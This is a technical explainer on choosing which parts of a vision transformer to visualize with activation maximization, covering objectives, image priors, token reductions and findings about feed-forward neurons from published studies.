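# Choosing which parts of a vision transformer to visualize with activation maximization

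## What can be maximized inside a vision transformer?

Activation maximization is a technique for studying what a neural network has learned. A researcher picks one part of the network, starts from an image of random noise, and gradually changes the pixels to make that part respond more strongly. The network's weights stay fixed. If this works, the final image shows the pattern that the part detects, such as a texture, a dog's face, or a wheel. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, credits the idea to a 2009 paper by Erhan, Bengio and others. It compares the method to the experiments in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat and found a brain cell that fired for edges at a particular angle.

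An alternative to synthesizing an image is to search a collection of photographs for ones that activate the unit. This helps, but it can leave the cause of the activation unclear. If a unit activates for a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause could be the bird or the branch, and a synthetic image can sometimes show which.

Researchers developed activation maximization on convolutional networks, where choosing which part to visualize is fairly easy. Vision transformers have many more kinds of parts, and the same procedure produces recognizable objects for some of them and something close to static for others.

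### One image through ViT-B/16

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. Its ViT-B/16 model ("B" for Base, 16 for the patch size) has 86 million parameters and is a common subject for visualization.

The network cuts a 224 by 224 pixel color image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 color values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers called a patch token. (The two numbers happen to match in this model size. The Large version maps the same patches to 1,024 numbers.) The network adds a learned position vector to every token, because the later layers have no other information about where a patch was in the image. It also puts one extra token at the front, the class token, which starts from a learned vector and doesn't correspond to any patch. The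 network then processes all 197 vectors in parallel.

Twelve blocks follow, all of the same design but with different weights. Each block contains an attention layer and then a feed-forward layer, also known as an MLP. Writing $z$ for the 197 token vectors, one block computes

$$z' = z + \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

MSA stands for multi-head self-attention. LN is layer normalization, which brings each token's vector to a standard mean and spread, then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Each layer takes a normalized copy of the token vectors as input and, as the plus signs show, adds its result to the originals rather than replacing them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of language models with the same layout, calls this running sum the "residual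 stream". After the twelfth block, each token's vector is a sum of 25 terms: the starting embedding, 12 attention outputs and 12 feed-forward outputs.

The attention layer is the only place where information moves between tokens. It has 12 heads, and each head works as follows:

1. From every normalized token, it computes three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value.
2. For a given token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with all 197 keys and divides by 8, the square root of 64. A softmax turns the results into 197 positive weights that sum to one.
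3. The head's output at that token is the average of all 197 value vectors under those weights.

The layer then concatenates the 12 outputs back into 768 numbers, multiplies them by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues show that this is equivalent to each head adding its own contribution independently, so it makes sense to study one head at a time.

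The feed-forward layer processes each token separately, using the same weights for all of them. Its first matrix maps the token's 768 normalized numbers to 3,072. Each of these passes through GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. A second matrix maps the results back to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The 3,072 values after GELU are the feed-forward neurons, and the 12 blocks have 36,864 in total.

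After the last block, the classifier normalizes the class token and applies a linear map to it, which yields one score, or logit, for each class (1,000 for the usual ImageNet classifier). The patch tokens affect the logits only through the information that attention has already moved from them into the class token. Classifying from the class token is conventional but not necessary, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging the patch tokens instead works about as well with a different learning rate.

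### Gradient ascent on the pixels

Let $a(x)$ be the chosen activation when the network processes image $x$. Activation maximization looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, a(x)$$

and approaches it by small steps along the gradient, starting from a random image $x_0$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

Finding a good step size $\epsilon$ takes trial and error. Activation maximization uses the same backpropagation that trains a network, but the gradient changes the input instead of the weights. It finds a local maximum, which may not be the global one.

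In this bare form, the method mostly fails. Nguyen and colleagues show an image produced by maximizing the "bell pepper" output of a convolutional classifier. The classifier gives it a high score and labels it "bell pepper", but a person sees only fine-grained noise.

Part of the reason is that the image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and each can change independently. Tiny changes to all of them, each in the direction that raises $a$, can add up to a very large activation, and nothing in the objective keeps neighboring pixels similar, as they are in photographs. Much the same process produces adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to flip a classifier's answer.

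The gradient also contributes to the noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, pointed to strided convolutions and pooling, which shrink the image inside a convolutional network and leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They added that nobody fully understood the noise. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested the idea on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. When they replaced max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, with average-pooling, the gradient lost much of its high-frequency power. An untrained copy of the original network had the same frequency profile as the trained one, so the high frequencies come from the architecture rather than from training.

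This seems to carry over only partly to transformers. A ViT has no pooling between its blocks, and Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering high frequencies out of the gradient improved their heatmaps less for a ViT than for convolutional networks. They suggest that ViT gradients are smoother to begin with. Yet in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues got high-frequency patterns from the queries, keys and values of a ViT even with several countermeasures switched on. Pooling cannot have caused those patterns, but the patch embedding, which moves across the image in strides of 16 pixels, might contribute to them.

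Whatever the cause, the usual cure is an image prior: some constraint or penalty that keeps the result closer to natural images. With a penalty $R(x)$ of strength $\lambda$, the problem becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \big(a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big).$$

Three remedies come up constantly:

- A total variation penalty makes $R$ the summed difference between neighboring pixels, which suppresses noise but also softens real edges.
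- Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, so a pattern that works only at one exact alignment gains little.
- A Fourier parametrization applies the ascent to the image's frequency components in place of its pixels, usually rescaled so that fine detail does not outrun broad shapes.

The second and third of these do not need a penalty term. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the third steers the ascent to different images or just reaches the same ones faster.

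These tools are still in use. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing what a network has learned, combines total variation with random transformations and a penalty on large pixel values. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a stricter Fourier method, which fixes the strength of every frequency and optimizes only the phases, which roughly determine where the patterns fall in the image.

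### From channels to targets

In a convolutional network, the obvious choice is to maximize a whole channel. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and records the response at each position. These responses form a channel, a grid of numbers in which every entry measures the same pattern at a different place. Olah and colleagues list several possible objectives, including a single position in a channel, a whole channel, an entire layer and a class logit, and they used the whole channel for most of their images.

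Too many parts of a transformer look like channels. Any one coordinate of the feed-forward layer, read at all 196 patch tokens, gives a 14 by 14 grid of numbers. So does a coordinate of the residual stream, a key or a value, and the network computes keys and values with the same weights at every token, as a convolution would. A unit's position in the grid also doesn't limit which parts of the image it can depend on, because attention spans the whole image from the first block, whereas an early convolutional unit depends on a small neighborhood.

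Different groups maximize different things. Ghiasi and colleagues define a "feature" as one coordinate stacked over all patches, and they usually take it from the 3,072 values after GELU. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, also use ViT-B/16, but their "channel" is a hidden dimension of a transformer layer, aggregated over all tokens. The two sets of images therefore show different parts of the network, apart from any difference in optimization. The same ambiguity affects Grad-CAM, a popular method for drawing heatmaps of the image regions behind a classifier's decision. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found that 101 of 175 papers applying it to ViTs cited only methods made for convolutional networks, although one ViT-B/16 allows well over 100 plausible choices of feature map, layer and weighting.

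It helps to write the target out in full. Let $h_p(x)$ be the vector at some site in the network for token $p$. Then most of the objectives in use have the form

$$a(x) = \rho_{\,p \in S} \, \big( w \cdot h_p(x) \big),$$

and specifying one means making three choices.

The site determines $h$: which block, and which point within it.

The vector $w$ specifies the coordinate or direction to maximize. If $w$ has a one in place $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the dot product is coordinate $i$, but $w$ can also be any other direction in the space.

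The set $S$ specifies which tokens to count, and the token reduction $\rho$ turns their values into one number. $S$ might be all the patch tokens, a single patch token or only the class token, and $\rho$ might be a sum, a mean or a maximum. At 384 by 384 pixels, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues often used for fine-tuning, the same patch size gives 576 patch tokens. A sum over patch tokens grows with the image size while a mean does not, so a fixed penalty $\lambda R(x)$ weighs differently against the sum when the resolution changes.

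Choosing $w$ is especially difficult because a single coordinate may not represent a single feature. Olah and colleagues show a unit in a convolutional network that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned directions, in an attempt to recover the features' directions. *SALVE* maximizes the autoencoder's outputs instead of those of the original neurons.

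The table lists the quantities that can be maximized in a single block of ViT-B/16, in the order they are computed. The last column describes only the step that produces each quantity, but in a looser sense everything after the first attention layer carries information from the whole image.

| Site | Width per token | Elementwise nonlinearity here? | Has this step just mixed in other tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
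| Residual stream entering the block | 768 | No | No |
| Normalized input to attention | 768 | No | No |
| Queries, keys, values | 64 per head for each; 768 over 12 heads | No | No |
| Attention weights | 197 per head | No; the softmax acts across tokens | It compares tokens but moves nothing yet |
| Head outputs, before the output matrix | 64 per head; 768 over 12 heads | No | Yes |
| Attention layer's output | 768 | No | Yes |
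| Residual stream after attention | 768 | No | Yes, by adding the attention output |
| Normalized input to the feed-forward layer | 768 | No | No |
| Feed-forward hidden layer, before GELU | 3,072 | No | No |
| Feed-forward neurons, after GELU | 3,072 | Yes | No |
| Feed-forward layer's output | 768 | No | No |
| Residual stream leaving the block | 768 | No | No |

The class logits are missing because they come after the last block. A logit needs no token reduction, since the classifier already outputs one number per class. Most people maximize the logit rather than the softmax probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. Olah and colleagues also got better-looking images from the logits.

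Only the GELU activations have a yes in the third column of the table. GELU acts on each of the 3,072 coordinates separately, which gives some reason to expect single coordinates to be meaningful there. Ghiasi and colleagues also obtained their legible images at this site.

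## How are images made for feed-forward neurons?

Ghiasi and colleagues made the first large set of images for feed-forward neurons, mostly from ViT-B/16. They used the gradient ascent described above, with a total variation penalty and three random alterations to the image.

### The procedure

Let $h_{p,i}(x)$ be the value of neuron $i$ after GELU, in a chosen block, at patch token $p$. The quantity to maximize is that neuron's sum over all the patch tokens,

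$$a(x) = \sum_{p} h_{p,i}(x),$$

which rewards the neuron's preferred pattern wherever it appears in the image. The full problem is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_{k=1}^{8} \Big[\, a\big(T_k(x)\big) - \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}\big(T_k(x)\big) \Big].$$

Each $T_k$ is a random alteration of the image, TV is total variation, and $\lambda$ is 0.00005. (The formula printed in the paper has a plus sign before the TV term, which would reward noise. The text describes the term as regularization, so the sign should be a minus.)

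The ascent starts from random noise and repeats these steps 400 times:

1. Make eight copies of the current image and shift each one by a random amount, up to 32 pixels (two patches) in either direction along each axis. This is jitter.
2. Change the colors of each copy. For each of the three color channels, draw one random factor between about 0.37 and 2.72 and one random offset between −1 and 1, then multiply the whole channel by the first and add the second. This is ColorShift.
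3. Add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. The standard deviation of the noise falls in a straight line from 0.5 at the first step to 0 at the last.
4. Run the eight copies through the frozen network and compute the gradient of the bracketed sum with respect to the one image underneath them.
5. Update that image with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each value. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and follows a cosine curve down to 0.

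Making one image takes at most 90 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2018. Making one for each of the 36,864 feed-forward neurons in ViT-B/16 would take up to 38 days on a single card.

In experiments on convolutional networks, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) found that jitter makes images crisp but doesn't fix unnatural colors or fragments that repeat without forming a sensible whole.

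ColorShift comes from *Plug-In Inversion* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group about making images for whole classes instead of neurons. It was meant to address the fact that the right weight for a total variation penalty differs from network to network. The group tested it on the "ATM" class of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Without ColorShift, a small weight gave noisy images and a large one gave blurry images. Adding ColorShift made the weight hardly matter, and the method worked even with no penalty. They suspect that an image can otherwise score well just by having natural enough colors and textures. When the colors keep changing at random, the ascent has to find shapes that the network recognizes under any coloring. The finished images have odd colors, though, so the color of a neuron's image is weak evidence about what the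 neuron prefers.

Averaging over several altered copies also comes from *Plug-In Inversion*, which used up to 32 copies. Using more copies gave slightly better images, but one or two were already satisfactory. This matters for vision transformers because memory limits the batch size.

Ghiasi and colleagues call the third alteration "Gaussian smoothing", a confusing name for something that adds noise. A Gaussian blur would average each pixel with its neighbors. Here the smoothing applies to the objective instead. Averaged over many draws of the noise $\epsilon$, the ascent climbs

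$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[a(x+\epsilon)\big],$$

which is the original objective averaged over a neighborhood of $x$. A narrow peak, of the kind that an adversarial pattern exploits, mostly disappears in this average, while a broad one survives. As the noise shrinks, the objective returns to its original form and finer detail can settle. True blurring can follow a similar schedule. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, a Gaussian blur whose radius shrank during the ascent worked as well as total variation when combined with jitter.

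### From gravel to morbidity

The images change with depth much as they do in convolutional networks. In ViT-B/32, a version with 32-pixel patches, images for neurons in the early blocks show edges and textures. Deeper blocks give parts of objects, and the last blocks give recognizable objects.

Some neurons in ViT-B/16 are easy to describe. The image made for one in block 5 looked like gravel. Another, in block 6, seems to respond to grass together with snow, and one in the last block responds most to shopping carts. The grass-and-snow neuron detects a background, which a classifier might be expected to ignore.

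That observation led Ghiasi and colleagues to test the whole network. They used ImageNet's bounding boxes to black out the main object in each photograph and measured how often the right class was still among the network's top five predictions. ViT-B/16 kept 32% of its accuracy on full images, while ResNet-50 kept 19%. This supports the idea that the transformer can use backgrounds, but it doesn't show that this particular neuron contributes.

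CLIP is a family of OpenAI models trained to match images with their captions. For one neuron in layer 10 of a CLIP vision transformer, the optimized image shows what look like skulls and tombstones. The ImageNet photographs that activated this neuron most include zombies, skeletons and bloody weapons. For another neuron in the same layer, the optimized image shows a disco ball, and the photographs show boomboxes, speakers, a record player and a performer. The researchers describe the first neuron as responding to morbidity and the second as responding to music.

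Other CLIP neurons seem to match the kind of phrases found in captions. The image made for one neuron has sharp internal boundaries, and the photographs that activate it most are sets of pictures placed side by side, such as the stages of taking apart an iPod. The researchers connect this neuron with phrases like "before and after" or "step-by-step". Another neuron responds to scenes viewed from above.

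*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) had already found neurons for broad concepts in versions of CLIP with a convolutional image network. OpenAI lists religious iconography, facial expressions and famous people among the concepts. Goh and colleagues had trouble getting feature visualization to work on the largest CLIP models, and didn't know why.

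The CLIP results call for caution for two reasons. People chose the label "morbidity" after looking at a handful of photographs, and a narrower one, such as "horror imagery", would fit them about as well. The researchers also attribute these neurons to training with language, because they didn't see such neurons in transformers trained only as classifiers. But CLIP was also trained on different images, from the open internet rather than ImageNet's thousand classes, so the comparison can't establish whether the language or the images produced these neurons.

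The recipe also works beyond the plain ViT. The study covers 38 models, including the two plain ViTs and six versions of DeiT, which has a similar design but needs less training data. The other 30 belong to the Swin, Twins, PiT, CoaT and ConViT families, which change the attention layers or borrow ideas from convolutional networks. Because the designs vary so much, the legible images are unlikely to depend on one particular set of weights.

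### Checking the images against photographs

An optimized image can mislead on its own. Judging by its top photographs, one CLIP neuron seems to detect many copies of the same thing, whatever that thing is. But its optimized image shows a crowd of people, so someone who saw only that image would naturally conclude that the neuron detects people.

Gradient ascent finds one local maximum, so a synthetic image may show only one of the things that a neuron responds to. For example, the music neuron's image shows a disco ball, and nobody could guess from it that the neuron also responds to boomboxes. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore pair every synthetic image with the ImageNet photographs that activate the same neuron most strongly, which give a better idea of the range. Running a model over the ImageNet validation set to find these photographs took under 20 minutes on one graphics card.

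The synthetic image may not be needed at all. For convolutional networks, Zimmermann and others found in 2021 that top-activating photographs can be more informative than optimized images, a result that Ghiasi and colleagues cite. But a synthetic image isn't limited to what is in ImageNet. If it agrees with the photographs, there is less reason to suspect that it is an adversarial pattern or that the photographs share something irrelevant.

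The third check is an activation map, which shows where in a photograph the neuron is active by plotting its value at each patch. The top photograph for the gravel neuron shows a lizard on a pebbly road. The map is bright on the pebbles and dark on the lizard, which rules out the lizard as the cause. The top photograph for the grass-and-snow neuron includes a wolf, and the map is dark on the patches that contain it.

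Reading the map this way assumes that a token deep in the network still describes its own patch, which attention doesn't guarantee. To test this, the researchers took each neuron's top photographs, blacked out every patch where the neuron's value was 0.5 or lower, and then blacked out a growing share of the remaining patches. If each patch's value depends on what is in that patch, the number of active patches should fall in a straight line. It did in every layer except the last. The shopping-cart neuron is in the last layer and its map is nearly uniform, so the map is little help in locating the cart.

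*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined directions learned by a sparse autoencoder and found that those in early layers often activate on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. Almost none of the full photograph is relevant in these cases, so the paper shows only the most active patches. The same approach would suit feed-forward neurons in the early blocks, which may respond to a texture that fills one patch of an otherwise unrelated photograph.

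### How strong is the evidence?

The study's main weakness is that its authors judged the images by eye. They report that feed-forward neurons gave much more interpretable images than queries, keys and values, and they show some failed examples. But they did not score legibility or count how many neurons of each kind produced a recognizable image, so readers can't tell whether the gap is 90% against 10% or 60% against 30%.

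An image made for a neuron is harder to score than one made for a class, because a neuron has no intended label. *Plug-In Inversion* checked its class images by running them through other networks. Those networks gave the intended label to 77% of the images made from a ViT-B/32, compared with 35% for images made with DeepDream, an older method. This test doesn't transfer directly to neuron images, but people could still have rated those images without knowing which component each one came from.

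### Later tools and uses

The most direct successors are hobbyist tools. *CLIP-ViT-Visualization* (zer0int, 2024) adapts the original code to run on all of OpenAI's CLIP vision transformers. The same developer has published a gallery of 8,192 files for layer 20 of a large CLIP model, a number consistent with one image and one caption for each of the layer's 4,096 feed-forward neurons. One caption reads "a close up of a spider on a colorful background".

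*CLIP DeepDream*, a related tool by zer0int, starts from a photograph instead of noise and amplifies the feed-forward neurons that respond to it most. The developer's notes on depth match the 2022 study only partly. Early layers give lines and zigzags, and middle layers give textures and then complex concepts, but the layers nearest the output give "a noisy mess of many many things". For a model with 24 layers, numbered from 0, the developer recommends layers 12 to 19. These are one person's impressions from trying to make attractive pictures, but they suggest that choosing a feed-forward neuron does not guarantee a clear image, and that the last few blocks of a large model may be poor places to look.

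Dong, Gui and colleagues (2025) also used such images as supporting evidence in *ReMem*, which studies why strong vision transformers are often poor teachers for smaller networks. They set one feed-forward neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the class token's final vector changed, relative to its length. They ranked neurons by the largest such change across the example images, then visualized the top ten in a late block of a ViT-B.

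Those images show complete objects. Beside each one is the training photograph for which zeroing the neuron changed the model's output most, and the two match closely. This is a stronger check than choosing the photograph by activation, because a neuron can be very active without affecting the output. In the early blocks, and in weaker models, the most critical neurons rarely gave recognizable objects. However, Dong and colleagues don't explain how they made the images. They also picked the neurons with the most influence on the class token, whose images are probably the most likely to look like classes, so the result may not hold for a typical neuron.

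One experiment helps to explain why the images change with depth. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained a network that applies a single block 12 times. It reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for a normal ViT-B trained the same way. In an ordinary ViT, neuron 500 in block 2 and neuron 500 in block 10 have different weights and are unrelated. This network uses the same weights at every step, so the researchers could follow the same neuron through the whole computation.

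Byra and colleagues did this for three neurons. The optimized images show simple repeating textures at early steps and more structured patterns at later steps, even though the neurons are the same. So the progression can come from changes in the token vectors a neuron receives, without different weights at each depth. The sample is small, and the researchers present the images only as an illustration.

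This experiment may not have used the same target as the 2022 study. Byra and colleagues describe their neurons as belonging to the "FFN output layer" (FFN means feed-forward network). Taken literally, that means the 768 numbers the layer adds to the residual stream, not the 3,072 values after GELU. *Transformer and Mixer Features*, an independent set of visualizations made with jitter and a true Gaussian blur, also maximizes the output of the feed-forward layer. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traces how neurons in successive blocks jointly affect a prediction, but it defines a neuron as an output of the first linear layer, before GELU.

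Whether the neuron is measured before or after GELU changes the ascent. After GELU, a token where the neuron is strongly negative contributes almost nothing to the sum and almost no gradient. Before GELU, the same token lowers the sum, so the ascent can make progress by raising its value from very negative to slightly negative, without the neuron ever becoming active there. Comparing two sets of "MLP neuron" images therefore requires knowing which of these three points each set came from.

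## Should the objective cover one token or all of them?

A feed-forward neuron has a separate value for each token. On a 224 by 224 image, ViT-B/16 computes each neuron 197 times, once for each of the 196 patches and once for the class token. The token reduction has to turn these values into one number, so two groups that both measure a neuron after GELU can still maximize different things if they use different reductions.

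The usual objectives come from convolutional networks, where *Feature Visualization* distinguished maximizing one position from maximizing a whole channel. The software library Lucent offers both and defaults to the mean over all positions. Its single-position version uses the center of the grid unless the user picks another position, according to Lucent's *Native Objectives*. For transformers, Ghiasi and colleagues sum over only the patch tokens, while Zhu and Cangelosi's indexing covers every token, so their total presumably includes the class token.

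### What each rule rewards

Let $u_p$ be the neuron's value at token $p$ before GELU, and $h_p = \mathrm{GELU}(u_p)$ its value afterwards. The gradient of the sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\sum_{p} h_p = \sum_{p} \frac{\partial h_p}{\partial x} = \sum_{p} \mathrm{GELU}'(u_p)\,\frac{\partial u_p}{\partial x}.$$

When the objective covers all tokens, each update adds together the pixel changes that would raise each token's value. If a token's value depended only on its own 16 by 16 square, this would amount to 196 separate problems with the same weights, and so with nearly the same answer. The best image would be one small tile repeated 196 times. Real tokens also depend on other patches and have different position vectors, and jitter stops the pattern from relying on the patch grid, but the objective still favors repetition. A later section covers distribution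 matching as a possible fix.

The factor $\mathrm{GELU}'(u_p)$ determines how much each token contributes to the gradient. It is about 1.09 at $u_p = 2$, 0.5 at zero, and less than a hundred-thousandth in size at $-5$, so tokens where the neuron is far below zero contribute almost nothing. GELU reaches its lowest value, about $-0.17$, near $u_p = -0.75$, and its slope is slightly negative to the left of that point. At $u_p = -1.4$ the slope is about $-0.13$, so the ascent pushes such a token further from firing. Maximizing the sum after GELU therefore tends to strengthen the tokens that already respond, and the random starting image partly determines which tokens those are. Jitter and added noise should weaken this effect, since they give every token repeated chances to cross into the active range.

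Dividing by the number of tokens $N$ turns the sum into the mean. The two have the same maximum when nothing else is in the objective. With a penalty they differ, because maximizing

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_p - \lambda R(x)$$

is the same as maximizing $\sum_p h_p - N\lambda R(x)$. Someone who switches the earlier recipe to the mean and wants the same balance must lower its total variation weight from 0.00005 to about 0.00000026. Leaving the weight unchanged makes the penalty 196 times as strong relative to the activation, which could easily pass for a difference between neurons or models. The step size changes too: plain gradient ascent would take steps 196 times smaller, while Adam would take nearly the same ones, because it rescales the steps by the typical size of the gradient.

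Taking the maximum over tokens passes gradient only through the token with the highest activation at that step. This behaves like a single-token objective, except that gradient ascent determines the position, which can change from one step to the next with jitter.

A single-token objective fixes the position in advance, but the jitter in the previous section's recipe moves the image by up to 32 pixels in each direction. Over many steps, one 16-pixel patch therefore samples an 80-by-80-pixel area, and a picture meant to show what that patch responds to would be smeared over 25 patches. Less jitter should help, although this follows from the geometry and not from an experiment.

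### A worked example

One neuron could activate differently on three images. In image A, it has a value of 1 at all 196 patch tokens, as it might for a faint texture that fills the frame. In image B, it has a value of 12 at ten tokens and 0 elsewhere, as it might for one well-drawn object. In image C, it has a value of 300 at a single outlier token and 0 elsewhere.

| Token reduction | Image A | Image B | Image C |
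|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 196 | 120 | 300 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.53 |
| Maximum | 1 | 12 | 300 |
| One fixed token | 1 | 12 or 0 | 300 or 0 |
| Mean of the ten largest | 1 | 12 | 30 |
| Sum without the four largest | 192 | 72 | 0 |

The sum is higher for A, the faint texture, and the maximum is higher for B, the object. Both results are reasonable, since maximizing the sum finds images that keep the neuron active over a large area, while maximizing the maximum finds images that activate it strongly somewhere. B would also have the higher sum if its object grew to cover 17 tokens or appeared twice. This is why images made with the sum so often repeat the same thing many times.

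Repetition in such an image is poor evidence that the neuron detects repetition. The optimized image for the CLIP neuron showed a crowd of people, but the objective could have produced the crowd. The evidence that this neuron detects "many of the same thing" comes from the photographs that activate it most, which were not optimized.

Image C scores highest under the sum, the mean, the maximum and the average of the ten largest values. It does not score highest under a rule that drops the extreme tokens, as in the last row. The discussion of high-norm tokens below covers whether real networks produce anything like image C.

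### Images made for a single patch

Two sets of visualizations compare maximizing activations at one patch with maximizing them at all patches. *Transformer and Mixer Features* does this for feed-forward outputs in a ViT with 32-pixel patches. When the target is one neuron at one patch, the pattern generally appears in that patch's part of the image. Maximizing all the outputs at one patch together gives a similar result, with a bright square at the patch's location.

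The same procedure gives a different result for an MLP-Mixer, a network that replaces attention with a feed-forward layer running across the patches. In a Mixer, a neuron at one patch typically responds to the whole image or to a region unrelated to its own patch. By block 4, some of the images do not show which patch the target neuron belonged to. The concentration in the ViT images is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the optimizer. When the objective covers all patches, the images from the two architectures look much more alike, so the all-patch objective hides a real difference in how they mix information.

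Another test in the same work was to re-create a photograph from the values at only the first 28 patches, roughly the top two rows. This succeeded for Mixers and failed for ViTs, as expected if each ViT token mostly describes its own square. The result depends somewhat on how the match is measured. When the optimization compared the angles between vectors instead of the distances, information did spread between patches in the ViT, but the pictures were poor.

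In the slide deck *Further Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision Models*, Ottlik examined this question for individual neurons in DeiT-S/16, a small ViT with 16-pixel patches. For neurons in the earliest feed-forward layer, optimizing at the top-left patch produces a small "ball", as Ottlik calls it, in that corner and a more general texture over the rest of the image. The ball is either a solid color or a texture. For one neuron, changing the target patch only moves the ball. Other neurons are less consistent, and the background usually changes less between patches than the ball does.

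The background may not show what the neuron mainly responds to. A single-token objective doesn't keep the other 195 squares blank, and they influence the target at least a little through attention, so the ascent fills them with whatever helps slightly. Ottlik fed a few test images to the neuron with the sliding ball, in what Ottlik calls naive tests, and found that it seemed to respond more strongly to blue than to the brownish-yellow pattern in the background. The values on the slide go as low as $-2.46$, which GELU can't output, so Ottlik must have read the neuron at some other point, most likely just before GELU.

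Ottlik found that optimizing the same neurons across all patches "often (not always!)" gave a good summary. The all-patch images get clearer in successive layers, from coherent textures to the beginnings of faces in the third layer and clearer faces and eyes in the fourth. The patterns stay mostly uniform across the image but show more interruptions in deeper layers. Ottlik made several thousand images for the first five layers and judged them by eye, without counting how often the summary failed, so the evidence supports no claim stronger than "often", and only for early layers of one small model.

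### Why activations stay near their patch

Attention spans the whole image, so the network has to learn this locality. The residual stream makes that easy because each layer adds to a patch's description without erasing it. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu et al. (2021) found that the stream's skip connections carry representations faithfully to higher layers, and that patch tokens there still correspond to their own positions in the image.

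When Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT to classify from the average of its patch tokens instead of a class token, localization in the higher layers became weaker. This makes sense because each patch token then has to contribute directly to the classification. An activation map from such a model is a less reliable guide to where the evidence lies.

The last block is the exception, as the masking test in the previous section showed. In a second experiment, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier head trained on the class token and applied it, unchanged, to single patch tokens after the last block. It classified 75.75% of ImageNet validation images correctly on average, compared with 84.20% from the class token. Many patches show only background, such as sky, so by then each token must hold information from the whole image. Ghiasi and colleagues present this as a disagreement with Raghu and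 colleagues, who saw strong localization through the last block, but the two groups agree about the earlier blocks.

In the earlier blocks, each token's gradient falls mostly on its own surroundings, so maximizing the sum over tokens is like solving many small problems with similar solutions, which favors a repeated pattern. In the last block, all the tokens have roughly the same value, so the sum is close to 196 times any one of them and the choice of reduction should matter much less.

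In a classifier that reads only the class token, the last block's outputs at the patch tokens never affect the loss (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026, *The Explainability Illusion*). So training shapes a feed-forward neuron in that block only through its value at the class token, and summing over the patches maximizes numbers that the model never uses. The shopping-cart neuron still gave a recognizable image, presumably because the patch tokens hold much the same information as the class token by that stage. For that block, the class token is the more natural place to read a neuron. A later section covers how it behaves as a target.

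### When a feature fires away from its object

Locality means that a token's value depends on what is near it, but evidence for an object may still sit outside the object. Schaffer and colleagues tested this across dozens of models. They applied each model's own output head to its patch tokens, usually one layer before the end, and compared the correct class's score on the object with its score on the background. In a standard ViT-B/16 classifier, the object's tokens scored higher in 98.4% of images. They did so in only 2.0% of images in CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 1.4% in DeiT-S/16, the architecture that Ottlik studied. A ViT-B/16 classifier trained with a different optimizer reached only 6.4%. All of these classifiers were accurate, so higher scores on the background don't mean that a model is broken.

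These are scores for whole classes late in the network, so they don't contradict Ottlik's balls in the first layers. But they show that a result for ViT-B/16 may not hold for a closely related model, so locality has to be checked for each model.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found individual features that work this way. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2-B, a ViT trained without labels. Some of the latents most important for classifying rabbits, foxes and cats fire almost everywhere except on the animal. These latents, which the paper calls "Elsewhere" concepts, stop firing when the animal is removed from the image, so they aren't background detectors.

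An optimized image for such a feature would be easy to misread. Under the sum, the best image should contain a small animal, because the feature needs the animal but doesn't fire on the tokens it covers. Under a single-token objective, the animal should appear anywhere except in the chosen patch, and a reader who looked only at that patch would conclude that the feature detects grass. These are predictions, because Fel and colleagues studied photographs, and their features are autoencoder latents, not single neurons. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) similarly warn in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that, for photographs, showing the patches where a latent is most active works only if the latent is spatially localized, and some aren't.

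By contrast, some features fire on only one or a few patches of any photograph, like the early-layer directions mentioned in the previous section. Maximizing the sum over tokens still favors an image filled with the feature. This does little harm for a texture, because the repeated pattern is still the right one. For something that normally occurs once, such as an eye, the result is an image full of eyes that resembles no photograph the feature responds to. Maximizing the largest activation across tokens, or the activation at a single interior token, seems better here, though no published comparison settles it.

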